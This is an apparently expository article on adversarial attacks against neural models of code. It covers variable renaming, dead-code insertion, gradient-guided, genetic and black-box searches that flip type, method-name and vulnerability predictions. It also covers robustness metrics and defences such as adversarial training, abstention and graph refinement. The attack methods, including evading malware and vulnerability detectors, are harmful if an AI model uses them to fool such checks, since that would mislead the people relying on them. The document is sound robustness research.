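The experiments date from 2019 and did not involve type prediction. In one, the network code2vec predicted a Java method's name from its body. It named a sorting method `sort` with 98.54% confidence, but after DAMP renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97% confidence. In the other, two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, filled a gap in C# code with one of a few variables of a suitable type. Yefet and colleagues attacked only predictions that had been correct and gave the random searches the same number of tries. The table lists the share of predictions that each search made wrong.

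| Network | Task | Edit | DAMP | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | method names, Java | rename one variable | 94.0% | 65.9% |
| code2vec | method names, Java | add one unused variable | 78.2% | 45.1% |
| GGNN | choice of variable, C# | rename one variable | 42.0% | 3.8% |
| GNN-FiLM | choice of variable, C# | rename one variable | 16.5% | 4.4% |

How much the gradient helps depends on the model. Random names overturned two in three of code2vec's predictions but hardly any of the graph networks', though the random search on the graph networks changed only one character at a time. The tasks also differ, because code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, which puts many wrong answers close to the correct one, whereas the graph networks choose among two to five variables. In the C# tests, the renamed variable was never the correct answer or the intended wrong one, and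 it could be in a different method. Renaming a variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj` made GGNN choose the wrong field elsewhere in the file.

Choosing a replacement name by simple counting sometimes worked better than using the gradient. For each of ten wrong method names used as targets, Yefet and colleagues took the variable name most closely associated with it in the training data as the replacement. This beat DAMP for four of the ten, including `mergeFrom`, where it succeeded 91.0% of the time compared with 89.6% for DAMP. Code2vec had learned associations between names and answers, like the one between `hex` and strings, and anyone with the training data could exploit them without access to the network's internals.

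DAMP needs access to the internals of the target network or a similar one. Yefet and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train an imitation of the target and reuse the edits found on it, but they found no significant evidence that edits carried over from one of their networks to another trained on the same data.

### Sequences of edits

Both DAMP attacks change a single name. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a stronger opponent, the $k$-adversary, which applies $k$ edits and searches for the sequence that raises the loss most. They split the search in two because a gradient can be used to choose a name but not to decide whether to insert a loop or a print statement.

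The program first works through sequences of edits and applies each one, leaving a hole wherever an edit needs a new name or string. For example, adding dead code produces `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }`. The program then fills the holes using a single step of the gradient method from DAMP and keeps the version with the highest loss.

They used eight edits. Three rename local variables, parameters and fields, respectively. Three others insert dead code, add a print statement, and wrap the method in an error handler. Another replaces `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison, and the last unrolls one iteration of a `while` loop. Adding a print statement does not preserve semantics under Mahmud and colleagues' strict definition, because it produces output that the original program did not.

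Eight edits give $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of length five. These were too many to test, so for $k = 5$ Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled ten per program. In one test, raising the sample to 50 lowered the model's score from 29.7 to 27.4. They describe this as levelling off, but it also means that the ten-sequence results somewhat understate how much five edits can lower the score.

Here, too, the task was to predict a method's name from its body. The score is F1, which balances how much of the predicted name is right against how much of the real name the model found. Seq2seq reads the code as a sequence of word pieces, while code2seq reads paths through its syntax tree. These are the results for two of the four datasets, with ordinary training:

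| Model and language | No edits | One edit, random names | Five edits, random names | One edit, gradient | Five edits, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | 37.8 | 29.5 | 18.8 | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| seq2seq, Python | 28.9 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| code2seq, Java | 41.4 | 29.5 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| code2seq, Python | 37.4 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 15.6 |

In the random columns, only the names are random. The search still picks the most damaging of the eight edits or ten sequences. In three of the four rows, one edit with a well-chosen name did about as much damage as five edits with random names. Five edits with well-chosen names cut every model's score by more than half.

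Experiments have produced conflicting results about which edits do the most harm. Yefet and colleagues found renaming more effective than dead code and suggest that this is because a renaming changes every occurrence of the variable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the opposite. When they used the gradient to choose names, renaming a local variable in the Java data lowered the seq2seq score by 2.2 points, while adding dead code lowered it by 7.7 and adding the error handler by 9.4. They attribute this to the new words that inserted code brings into the program. The networks and scores differ too much to show which ranking is right, and neither may hold for type prediction, where the model makes a prediction for one position rather than a whole method.

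### Skipping edits that cannot matter

A search can also skip edits that cannot affect the prediction. In a graph network, changing a position cannot alter the prediction if no path of links leads from it to the queried position. Bielik and Vechev check for such paths in advance and try edits only at positions that have one. They combine this check, which works for both renamings and structural edits, with random search.

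This check saves little on an ordinary graph, where almost everything connects to everything else. It becomes useful once their training method has removed most of the links, though that method does not work for recurrent networks. In some cases so few positions remain that a program can try every valid renaming and prove the prediction robust against all of them. Gradient search does not need the check, because the gradient is already zero wherever a change has no effect.

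### What researchers test most

Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 papers published between 2019 and September 2024 that tested models of code with edits of this kind. Renaming was used in 86.5% of the papers, while 64.5% inserted dead code and 58% changed the control flow, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The reviewers say these edits are popular because they are easy to automate and unlikely to break a program. The papers most commonly applied the edits by fixed rules or at random, without feedback from the model.

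Some other methods use feedback without gradients. Genetic algorithms keep the edited programs that lower the model's confidence most and combine them into new ones. Another approach proposes random names and is more likely to accept those that reduce the model's confidence. Both can be used on commercial models whose internals are hidden, if the provider reports the model's confidence.

The most common tasks are detecting duplicated code and predicting method names, each in 29% of the 45 papers. The reviewers attribute this to well-known datasets. Java appears in 33 papers, Python in 19 and JavaScript in five. Only the study by Bielik and Vechev tests type prediction, and it is also the only one to use TypeScript.

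## How adversarial accuracy is measured and how far it falls

To measure a model's adversarial accuracy, researchers search for a harmful edit, such as a renaming, for every queried position in a test set and count the positions where the search finds none. Bielik and Vechev did this for five networks. The networks correctly predicted 83% to 89% of the types in the original programs, but only 45% to 52% of the predictions stayed correct under every edit tried.

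### The formulas

Let $D$ be a test set of $N$ cases, where $x$ is a program with a queried position and $y$ is the correct type there. For each $x$, let $T(x)$ be the original program together with every edited version that the tester tries. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer, accuracy is still the share of cases with $f(x)=y$, and

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\; \min_{x'\in T(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y].$$

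The minimum is 1 only if the model is right on every version of the program. One wrong answer makes it 0, and so does one abstention. Robustness with abstention is more lenient, because declining to answer does not count as a failure:

$$\text{robustness with abstention} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\; \min_{x'\in T(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\in\{y,\text{abstain}\}\big].$$

Bielik and Vechev use this last formula and call the result robustness. It equals adversarial accuracy for a network that always makes a prediction.

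Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed accuracy as long as $T(x)$ contains the original program. It takes the minimum over $T(x)$, so a position that the model gets wrong in the original contributes 0 regardless of the edits. In the paper's formula, $T(x)$ contains the original because the formula covers every subset of the valid edits, including the empty one. If $T(x)$ excluded the original, a position that the model got wrong there would count as robust whenever the model got it right after every edit.

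Robustness with abstention is never lower than adversarial accuracy, but it can be higher than accuracy. A model that never answers scores 100%, so the figure means little without the coverage, which is the share of positions where the model gives an answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model predicts the types at ten positions and a tester tries three renamings, A, B and C.

| Positions | Original | Renaming A | Renaming B | Renaming C |
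|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 and 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 and 6 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 7 and 8 | right | right | right | right |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Number right | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The model's accuracy is 80%. Its adversarial accuracy is 20%, because only positions 7 and 8 stay right throughout. The break rate is the share of originally correct predictions that at least one edit turns wrong, which is six out of eight, or 75%. Every prediction that survives all the edits was correct to begin with, so the break rate follows from the other two figures:

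$$\text{break rate} = 1-\frac{\text{adversarial accuracy}}{\text{accuracy}} = 1-\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.75.$$

If the model had abstained wherever the table has "wrong" for positions 1 to 6, its robustness with abstention would be 80%, but its adversarial accuracy would still be 20%.

### Why a finite search gives an upper bound

Nobody can try every valid edit to a long program. Adding another version to $T(x)$ can turn a robust position into a broken one but never the reverse, so the score can only fall or stay the same as the search continues. With $A_{\text{tried}}$ for the measured value and $A_{\text{all}}$ for the value over all valid edits,

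$$A_{\text{all}} \le A_{\text{tried}} \le \text{accuracy}.$$

The measured adversarial accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true value, and the bound is looser when harmful edits are rarer. If a share $q$ of random tries would break a prediction, $n$ independent tries all miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. A search with 1,300 tries will almost certainly break a prediction if one try in 100 is harmful, but it will miss 27% of the time if one in 1,000 is harmful and 88% of the time if one in 10,000 is.

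The bound also assumes that the edits are valid. Some edits can change the correct type, such as adding an argument to a jQuery call. If the tester still scores answers against the old type, the measured value may be lower than the true one.

Adversarial accuracy therefore depends on the attack budget, which is the number and kind of edits that the tester tried at each position. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues measured how much the search method matters. They trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to predict whether a C function contains a security flaw, then attacked it by renaming local variables. Every search drew on the same pool of plausible new names. A search that proposed names partly at random flipped 35.7% of the correct predictions. A greedy search, which starts with the variables that most affect the model's confidence,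 flipped 49.4%. Running a genetic algorithm on the functions where the greedy search had failed raised the total to 53.6%.

The model was the same each time, so its apparent fragility grew by half only because the search improved. The number of tries doesn't fully describe the budget either. Across all the tests, the greedy search sent the model about 83% fewer queries than the partly random one and still broke more predictions.

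A budget can also limit how many identifiers an attack replaces at once and where they are. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that replacing one identifier was enough to break many predictions, and that attacks succeeded more often as the limit rose. When the task was to summarise code in a sentence, attacks on identifiers in the method statement succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 27.1% for identifiers in statements that raise an error.

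### How Bielik and Vechev set up their test

Bielik and Vechev extended the software that Hellendoorn and colleagues wrote for DeepTyper and collected the same popular JavaScript and TypeScript projects from GitHub. They left out files with fewer than 100 or more than 3,000 tokens, and TypeScript header files, which declare types but don't contain the code itself. They also removed exact copies and near-copies, which made up about 10% of the files. They counted two files as near-copies if more than 70% of the distinct three-token sequences in the pair appeared in both files, and removed one of them.

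The resulting dataset has 3,000 programs, split equally between training, validation and testing. Each project is in only one of the three parts. The test programs contain 121,153 positions to predict, or about 120 per program.

The TypeScript compiler, version 3.4.5, computed the correct types from programmers' annotations, library declarations and all the files in a project. Unlike the original DeepTyper data, the dataset also has labels for constants and intermediate expressions, such as the sum `x + y`.

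There are only nine labels. Four are primitive types: string, number, boolean and void, which is the type of a function call that returns nothing. Another four are for functions that return each of these types, and the last, "other", covers every remaining type.

Two of the five networks, a plain LSTM and DeepTyper, are recurrent. DeepTyper has an extra layer that encourages predictions for the same variable to agree. The other three are graph networks. GCN, a graph convolutional network, combines the vectors of neighbouring nodes. GGNN, a gated graph network, also learns how much of each node's old vector to keep. GNT applies the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to a graph.

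With 1,300 random tries per position, the attack budget comes to as many as 157 million edited cases for each network.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives the results after ordinary training, as the median of three runs with different random seeds. The first two columns of figures come from Bielik and Vechev, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Network | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Positions that edits broke | Break rate |
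|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% | 44.9% | 43.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% | 52.4% | 36.0% | 40.7% |
| GCN | 82.6% | 49.1% | 33.5% | 40.6% |
| GNT | 89.3% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 46.9% |
| GGNN | 86.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 39.9% |

For GNT, the most accurate network, the search turned correct predictions into wrong ones at 41.9% of all positions, or about 51,000 of the 121,153. GNT had been right at 89.3% of positions, so it lost 46.9% of its correct predictions.

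Bielik and Vechev write that the networks fail on "every second sample", which is accurate if it includes positions that a network got wrong without any edit. Counted this way, the networks fail on 48% to 55% of positions. They already got 11% to 17% of all positions wrong in the original program, and the edits caused errors on another 34% to 43%.

The networks rank differently on accuracy and adversarial accuracy. GNT ranks first on accuracy but fourth on adversarial accuracy. GCN is the least accurate network by four points, yet it keeps more predictions correct under attack than GNT. Compared with DeepTyper, GNT is 0.9 points more accurate on ordinary code but 5.0 points less accurate under attack.

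The LSTM and DeepTyper differ even more sharply in adversarial accuracy. DeepTyper's is 7.5 points higher, although their ordinary accuracies are only 0.2 points apart, which is probably noise. DeepTyper's extra layer may explain the gap, because combining information from all occurrences of a variable could make one misleading context matter less, but the table alone is not enough to confirm this.

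Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. DeepTyper leads GGNN by 0.3 points on adversarial accuracy. The 121,153 positions come from about 1,000 programs, and errors in the same program tend to have the same cause, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of positions.

The models' ranking also depends on whether they are compared by adversarial accuracy or by break rate. The break rate measures how fragile a model's correct predictions are, while adversarial accuracy also depends on how many correct predictions it made before the attack. GCN and DeepTyper have nearly the same break rate, but DeepTyper gives more correct answers under attack because it started with more.

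In the talk *Robust Models for Source Code*, Bielik (2020) reported 89% accuracy and 48% robustness for type prediction, along with results for two other tasks. For naming Java methods, the F1 score fell from 39.2 to 19.6, and for detecting malware, accuracy fell from 99% to about 2%. The three results aren't directly comparable. F1 gives credit for partly correct names, so halving it doesn't mean that half of the predictions broke, and the malware test used edits to machine code. But malware detection is the task where a real opponent has a reason to search for the worst edit.

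### What the scores leave open

Predicting one of nine labels is much easier than the task programmers face. Every class and every array counts as "other", so a network that confuses one class with another after a renaming is still marked correct. Including constants probably raises the scores too, because a network should be able to recognise `16` as a number whatever the surrounding variables are called. Both choices may make the networks look more robust than they are at the positions where programmers most want help.

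Those positions include function parameters, which raise the opposite problem. Some of the broken predictions for parameters may be ones that no predictor could have kept correct, as with `name` in `greet`, and the table does not separate these from the rest.

Bielik and Vechev's results are for networks they trained for this test, not for the published systems. Their version of DeepTyper has nine possible labels, while the original had 11,830. The original could well be easier to mislead because it has so many more possible wrong answers, but they did not test it.

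The training set was also small, at about 1,000 programs. In an earlier draft of the paper, Bielik and Vechev repeated part of the experiment with 10,000. The accuracy of a graph transformer rose from 89.3% to 93.4%, but its adversarial accuracy fell slightly, from 54.9% to 54.4%. By these figures, its break rate rose from 39% to 42%. The extra data improved the network on ordinary code but did not make it more robust, as one would expect if names are as informative in the added programs as in the first thousand.

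The draft also shows how much the scores depend on the details of a test. The draft's test used 230 tries per position and fewer kinds of edit. The graph transformer's adversarial accuracy was 54.9% in the draft and 47.4% in the published version, a drop that more tries could explain. For an LSTM that read the nodes of the syntax tree, the draft reported an accuracy of 88.0% and an adversarial accuracy of 4.2%. The published LSTM has nearly the same accuracy but an adversarial accuracy of 44.9%. More tries cannot raise this score, so something else must have changed, perhaps the network's input or how the software applied the edits. Graph networks had much higher adversarial accuracy than recurrent ones in the draft, but a recurrent network, DeepTyper, has the highest in the published table.

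The published scores also combine edits that preserve a program's behaviour with edits that preserve only the correct type. A refactoring tool may rename a variable, but it will not replace one number with another or add an argument to a call. The table gives a single figure for all the edits, so it does not show how many of the failures a refactoring could cause.

Adversarial accuracy also doesn't measure how often an ordinary edit does harm. GNT's break rate of 46.9% means that nearly half of its correct predictions failed on at least one of 1,300 tries. If each of those predictions failed on exactly one try, a random try would break a correct prediction with probability $0.469/1300$, or about one in 2,800. If each failed on every try, the probability would be 46.9%. Adversarial accuracy is the same in both cases, though a programmer would run into failures constantly in the second and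 hardly ever in the first.

The tries were also larger than most edits programmers make. If the 0.4 in the paper's formula for the random rate is a standard deviation, a try with a positive rate changes about a third of the eligible places on average. A programmer who renames a variable usually changes nothing else in the file.

Allowing only names that a programmer might choose brings an attack closer to practice. Yang, Shi and colleagues applied this restriction in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* and asked four people with programming experience to rate the new names from 1 to 5 for how natural they looked and how well they kept the original meaning. The names averaged nearly 4, compared with 1.86 for names from a search without the restriction. The restricted search still broke 53.6% of CodeBERT's correct predictions about security flaws, so an attack can have a high break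 rate without strange names. However, it still searched for the worst case, which ordinary renaming does not do.

### How other measures can disagree

Researchers use several other measures of robustness, and the invented model with ten positions gets very different scores on them.

| Measure | Invented model |
|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy under renaming A | 0 points |
| Edited accuracy divided by original accuracy, renaming A | 1.00 |
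| Average accuracy over renamings A, B and C | 73% |
| Adversarial accuracy over all three | 20% |
| Attack success rate over all three | 75% |

Renaming A broke two predictions and corrected two others, so the number of correct predictions stayed the same, and a tester who tried only A would conclude that the model is perfectly robust. Renamings B and C broke predictions at different positions, which an average over the three cannot show. A tester who tried all three and counted the worst result at each position would conclude that the model is fragile.

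Papers that propose new attacks usually report attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. This equals the break rate when both cover the same cases, but they often do not. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, the rate covers only programs with at least one local variable, because the attack has nothing to rename in the others. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) counts only originally correct cases and also reports the average number of queries to the model, which makes budgets easier to compare.

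For tasks with graded answers, the attack success rate depends on what counts as success. In the 2026 paper, an attack on a code summary succeeds only if the summary's score for overlap with a reference text falls to zero. An attack that made the summary much worse but left a little of the reference wording would count as a failure.

The attack success rate leaves out predictions that were wrong before the attack, so it can make an inaccurate model look good. Suppose one model is right 40% of the time and loses 10% of its correct predictions under attack, while another is right 90% of the time and loses 40%. The first model has the lower attack success rate, but its adversarial accuracy is 36%, compared with 54% for the second.

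Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses data flow, predicted security flaws with accuracies of 63.8% and 63.7%. The attack by Yang, Shi and colleagues turned 53.6% of CodeBERT's correct predictions into wrong ones, compared with 77.0% of GraphCodeBERT's. When the task was to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the models again had nearly equal accuracies, but the attack succeeded on 27.8% of CodeBERT's correct predictions and only 8.0% of GraphCodeBERT's. For these two models, robustness on one task was therefore a poor guide to robustness on the other.

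Measuring the drop in accuracy under one fixed renaming takes less computation than searching for the worst name, and it is closer to an ordinary edit, which involves no such search. Shen and colleagues used this method on the 317 Python variables whose types could be inferred from nearby code. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, typed 82.6% of them correctly under their original names. Accuracy fell to 79.5% when a placeholder replaced each name and rose to 84.9% when the new name suggested a wrong type, but neither change was statistically significant.

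These figures are net changes. The rise to 84.9% is about seven more correct answers out of 317, which could mean that seven predictions changed or that 47 became right and 40 became wrong. Shen and colleagues tested for significance with McNemar's test, which compares the number of predictions that became right with the number that became wrong. It shows no difference whether two predictions or 40 change each way. The result is good evidence that the renamings did not lower accuracy much overall, but it doesn't show that individual predictions were stable.

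Separate accuracies do put limits on adversarial accuracy. If $a_0$ is the accuracy on the original programs and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the accuracies under $m$ fixed edits, then adversarial accuracy over all of these versions satisfies

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{j=0}^{m}(1-a_j)\Big) \;\le\; \text{adversarial accuracy} \;\le\; \min_j a_j.$$

Adversarial accuracy is lowest when the model fails at different positions in each version, and highest when the version with the most failures includes every position that fails in the others. For GPT-4o-mini, the three error rates of 17.4%, 20.5% and 15.1% add up to 53.0%, so its adversarial accuracy over the three versions is between 47.0% and 79.5%. The model could be anywhere from nearly as robust as its accuracy suggests to about as fragile as the networks from 2020 appeared under their much larger budget.

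Other researchers divide the edited accuracy by the original accuracy. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, did this for 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a language whose compiler can check the answers. They replaced all meaningful names, including those of types, with placeholders such as `T1` and `f1`. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 55.9%, a ratio of 0.62. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 81.9% to 52.7%, a ratio of 0.64. This ratio made o3 the most robust model in their main comparison, although it was less accurate than Claude both before and after the renaming.

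The ratio of edited to original accuracy favors models with lower original accuracy, much as attack success rate does. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives relative degradation, the measure used in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026). If the edited accuracy is adversarial accuracy, relative degradation equals the break rate. If it is accuracy under one fixed edit, relative degradation can be zero or negative even when many predictions change. For the invented model under renaming A, it is zero.

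Studies of code generation, in which tests check whether a model's program runs correctly, often report several of these measures together. *ReCode* (2022), a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has three. Robust Pass is the share of problems that a model solves on every edited version, and Robust Drop is the relative fall from its original score. Robust Relative is the share of problems whose result changes in either direction, so a wrong answer that becomes right also counts. For the invented model, Robust Relative would be 80%, because only positions 7 and 8 never change.

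These measures also rank real models differently. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that on the same set of Python problems, the CodeGen models scored better on Robust Pass than other models of the same size but worse on Robust Drop and Robust Relative. Part of the difference in Robust Relative arises because a model that solves few problems has few correct answers that can become wrong.

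*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) contains a more extreme case, from a test that swapped characters in the names of JavaScript functions. InCoder-1B, a small model, went from solving 7% of the problems to 5%, a Robust Drop of 25%. A QwenCoder model went from 60% to 39%, a drop of 35%. Under the worst of the renamings tried, the QwenCoder model still solved about eight times as many problems as InCoder, but InCoder looks more robust on both Robust Drop and Robust Relative (3% against 23%).

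## Training models to resist edits

In ordinary training, Bielik and Vechev's five networks learned only from unedited programs. Adding edited programs to the training data recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to edits. Bielik and Vechev improved on this by also letting a network decline to answer and by removing the parts of a program that a prediction does not need. When required to answer at every position, a network trained this way was correct under every edit at 67.0% of positions, compared with 52.1% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

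### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training does the same for the most damaging edited version of each example:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\delta \subseteq \Delta(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The inner maximum is the search for a harmful edit, and the outer minimum is the usual training. In the colour function, the search might find that renaming `hex` to `color` makes the network type the `substring` call as a boolean. The network then trains on the renamed code with "string" as the right answer, and the search repeats on the updated network. After many rounds, names in the training data predict types less reliably. A call to `substring` still always returns a string, so the network should learn to rely on the call.

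The search has to use little compute because training repeats it for every example. Bielik and Vechev made 20 random tries per position in each pass through the data, compared with 1,300 in the final test. In the earlier draft of their paper, they trained on every try that fooled the network, not only the worst one. The tries differ from pass to pass, so over 10 to 20 passes the search can produce 200 to 400 versions of the same position.

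The gains were small. Adversarial accuracy rose from 44.9% to 51.9% for the LSTM and from 52.1% to 57.9% for GGNN, but only from 49.1% to 49.3% for GCN. Edits had broken the LSTM's predictions at 43.3% of positions, so a gain of seven points offsets about a sixth of that loss. In the draft, adversarial training slightly lowered the graph transformer's adversarial accuracy, from 54.9% to 54.3%, and ten times as many training programs brought it only to 56.9%. The model's accuracy on unedited code rose from 89.3% to 90.3%.

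Bielik and Vechev blame the amount of code each prediction depends on. A file with 20 names to change has roughly $10^{60}$ renamed versions, and 400 tries are a negligible sample of them. The network has to learn from this sample that hundreds of other words in the file don't affect what `substring` returns.

Some positions, such as the parameter of `greet`, also have no robust answer to learn, so the loss there stays high whatever the network learns. Training still adjusts the network to reduce that loss, which may hinder learning at positions where a robust answer exists.

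Adversarial training worked somewhat better for naming Java methods, a task Ramakrishnan and colleagues also studied with their gradient-guided search. According to Bielik's talk, it raised the F1 score under attack from 19.6 to 27.5 and the score on unedited code from 39.2 to 40.6. Bielik also listed adversarial training as too resource-intensive for malware detection.

### Letting the network decline to answer

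When someone renames the parameter of `greet` to `x`, a reasonable response is to give no answer. Bielik and Vechev make this possible with a method from Liu and colleagues (2019). They add an "abstain" label to the nine types and change the loss. If $i$ is the correct label, the loss for an example is

$$-\log\big(p_i\, o_i + p_{\text{abstain}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label, $p_{\text{abstain}}$ is the probability that it gives to abstaining, and $o_i$ is a weight.

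The weight $o_i$ works like the odds in a bet. Probability placed on a type returns $o_i$ times the stake if that type is correct and nothing otherwise, while probability placed on abstaining is like money not bet, which keeps its value whatever the correct type is.

Suppose that a network is abstaining completely and considers moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of probability to a type that has a chance $q$ of being right. If the type is right, the quantity inside the logarithm grows from 1 to $1 + \varepsilon(o-1)$. If it is wrong, the quantity shrinks to $1-\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, the expected loss falls by about

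$$q\,\varepsilon(o-1) - (1-q)\,\varepsilon = (q\,o - 1)\,\varepsilon,$$

so answering pays only if $q$ is greater than $1/o$.

Training starts with the weight $o_i$ equal to the number of types, here nine. The most likely type always has a probability of at least 1/9, so the network gains nothing by abstaining and learns to answer everywhere. Bielik and Vechev then lower the weight step by step. At $o_i=2$, answering is better than abstaining only if the answer has a more than 50% chance of being right, and at $o_i=1.1$ the threshold rises to about 91%.

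When the weight reaches 1, the loss depends only on how much probability the network puts on wrong types, so a fully confident correct answer and a fully confident abstention both have zero loss. A network that started training at this point could minimize the loss by abstaining everywhere. The gradual schedule makes this less likely because, by the time abstaining has a low loss, the network already gives confident, correct answers at many positions, where switching to abstention would barely reduce the loss. Bielik and Vechev lower the weight to 1 only when they want no wrong answers. Otherwise they stop slightly above 1, just before the network would abstain everywhere.

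After training, the user sets a threshold $h$. The network predicts the most likely type if $1 - p_{\text{abstain}}$ is at least $h$, and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold makes the predictions more reliable but lowers coverage. A simpler method would use an ordinary network and discard low-probability predictions. Bielik and Vechev avoid this because ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data, such as some edited programs.

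A network that always abstains is useless but has 100% robustness with abstention, and one network in the draft came close to this. It was an LSTM trained to abstain unless it was certain, and edits made it give a wrong type at fewer than 0.1% of positions. However, it answered at only 8.5% of positions in the original programs, and it still gave the correct answer under every edit at just 0.13% of those, or about one in 9,000 of all positions. At nearly all the other positions it had answered, some edit somewhere in the file made it abstain.

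### Removing what a prediction does not need

A network can predict the type of a call to `parseInt` from little more than the function's name. In a graph network, the rest of the file can affect the prediction only through links, so removing those links removes its influence. Bielik and Vechev's method, representation refinement, removes as many links as it can while keeping the network's loss about the same.

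The method first scores how relevant each node is to a prediction. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each node's vector, adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and scales the totals so that they sum to 1 across all nodes. A high score means a small change to the node's vector would change the loss a lot.

It then keeps or removes links by kind. There are different types of link for syntax, for uses of the same variable, and for connecting a `return` statement to its function. A link's kind is its type plus the syntactic categories of the two nodes it connects, such as "identifier" or "binary expression". Removing a kind removes all links of that kind from every program.

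Choosing which links to remove by kind is imprecise, but if the method looked at the whole program first, a distant edit could change the choice and therefore the prediction, which the method is meant to prevent. The kinds also don't depend on the words in the code. `hex` and `color` are both identifiers, so renaming one to the other cannot affect which links remain.

Bielik and Vechev find the kinds to keep by solving a flow problem, which is easiest to picture as a system of pipes. Every link is a pipe, and all links of kind $q$ have the same capacity $c_q$. Each node with a score above a cutoff pumps in 100 times its score, rounded down, and all of this has to reach the queried node. If $f_{st}$ is the flow from node $s$ to node $t$, the problem is to

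$$\text{minimise } \sum_q c_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le f_{st} \le c_{\text{kind}(s,t)} \quad\text{and}\quad r_v + \sum_s f_{sv} = \sum_t f_{vt}.$$

Here $r_v$ is the amount pumped in at node $v$. It is negative at the queried node, where the flow leaves the system, and zero at irrelevant nodes. The last equation requires that whatever enters a node also leaves it. The method removes any kind whose capacity is zero, since it carries no flow. All training programs share the same capacities, so a kind that one program needs is available to the others at no extra penalty. This favours a small set of kinds that many programs can use.

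The paper works through a graph with six nodes, in which the network makes a prediction for node 1. Nodes 1 and 2 belong to category A, nodes 3 and 5 to category B, and node 6 to category D. The relevance scores are 0.3 for node 1 itself and 0.7 for node 6. Node 1 needs no link to reach itself, so the only task is to carry 70 units from node 6 to node 1. These are some of the links:

| Link | Kind | Flow | Result |
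|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 3 | D to B | 70 | kept |
| 3 → 1 | B to A | 70 | kept |
| 5 → 2 | B to A | 0 | kept, because 3 → 1 has the same kind |
| 1 → 3 | A to B | 0 | removed |
| 1 → 2 | A to A | 0 | removed |

The solution with the lowest total capacity, 140, assigns 70 to each of two kinds of link, D to B and B to A. The link from node 5 to node 2 remains, although it carries nothing. This is harmless because node 2 no longer has a link to node 1, so an edit at node 2 or anywhere below it cannot affect the prediction.

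The flow problem takes its relevance scores from the current network. If that network relies on a misleading name, the name will get a high score and its links will stay. Bielik and Vechev therefore train a network that can abstain, refine the graph, and then alternate between adversarial training on the smaller graph and further refinement until the number of links stops falling. Abstention also lets the method remove more links, because a network that had to answer everywhere without losing accuracy would need nearly every kind of link for some prediction.

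Refinement lets the 20 tries per pass cover a much larger share of the possible edits. If only one renameable identifier can still affect a prediction, and it has 1,000 possible names, 400 random replacements would cover about a third of those names.

### A chain of models

A single network trained in this way still predicts types at few positions, so Bielik and Vechev train several in sequence. The first network predicts types where it can do so reliably. The training program writes those types into the code, removes those positions from the training data and trains another network on the rest. It repeats this until a new network adds no predictions.

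In the colour function, the first network can type the call to `parseInt` as a number. The next network then receives an assignment with a number on the right, and it can learn to give the variable on the left, `v`, the same type. This rule doesn't depend on the names `hex` or `v`. A static analyser works similarly, applying its rules repeatedly until they give no new types.

Separate networks can also ignore different parts of the program. The type of the `parseInt` call does not depend on its arguments, but to predict the type of `radix`, a network needs to use the fact that `radix` is the second argument of `parseInt`. A single network for both predictions would need to keep the links to the arguments, so edits to the arguments could affect its prediction for the call.

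In the draft, the chain had five networks when Bielik and Vechev allowed no errors on the training data and 12 when they allowed 1%. With the 1% allowance, a single network predicted a type at 18% of positions and the whole chain at 39%. If an early network predicts a wrong type, all later ones use it as evidence, but the strict accuracy targets keep such errors rare.

For users who want a predicted type at every position, Bielik and Vechev train a final model without the accuracy target. It predicts types at all the remaining positions, using the types that the earlier networks supplied.

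### What the combined method achieved

When allowed to abstain, GNT reached an accuracy of 99.93% and a robustness with abstention of 99.98%, but it answered at only 29.3% of positions. It gave the correct answer under every edit at 90.0% of those, or about 26% of all positions ($0.293 \times 0.900$).

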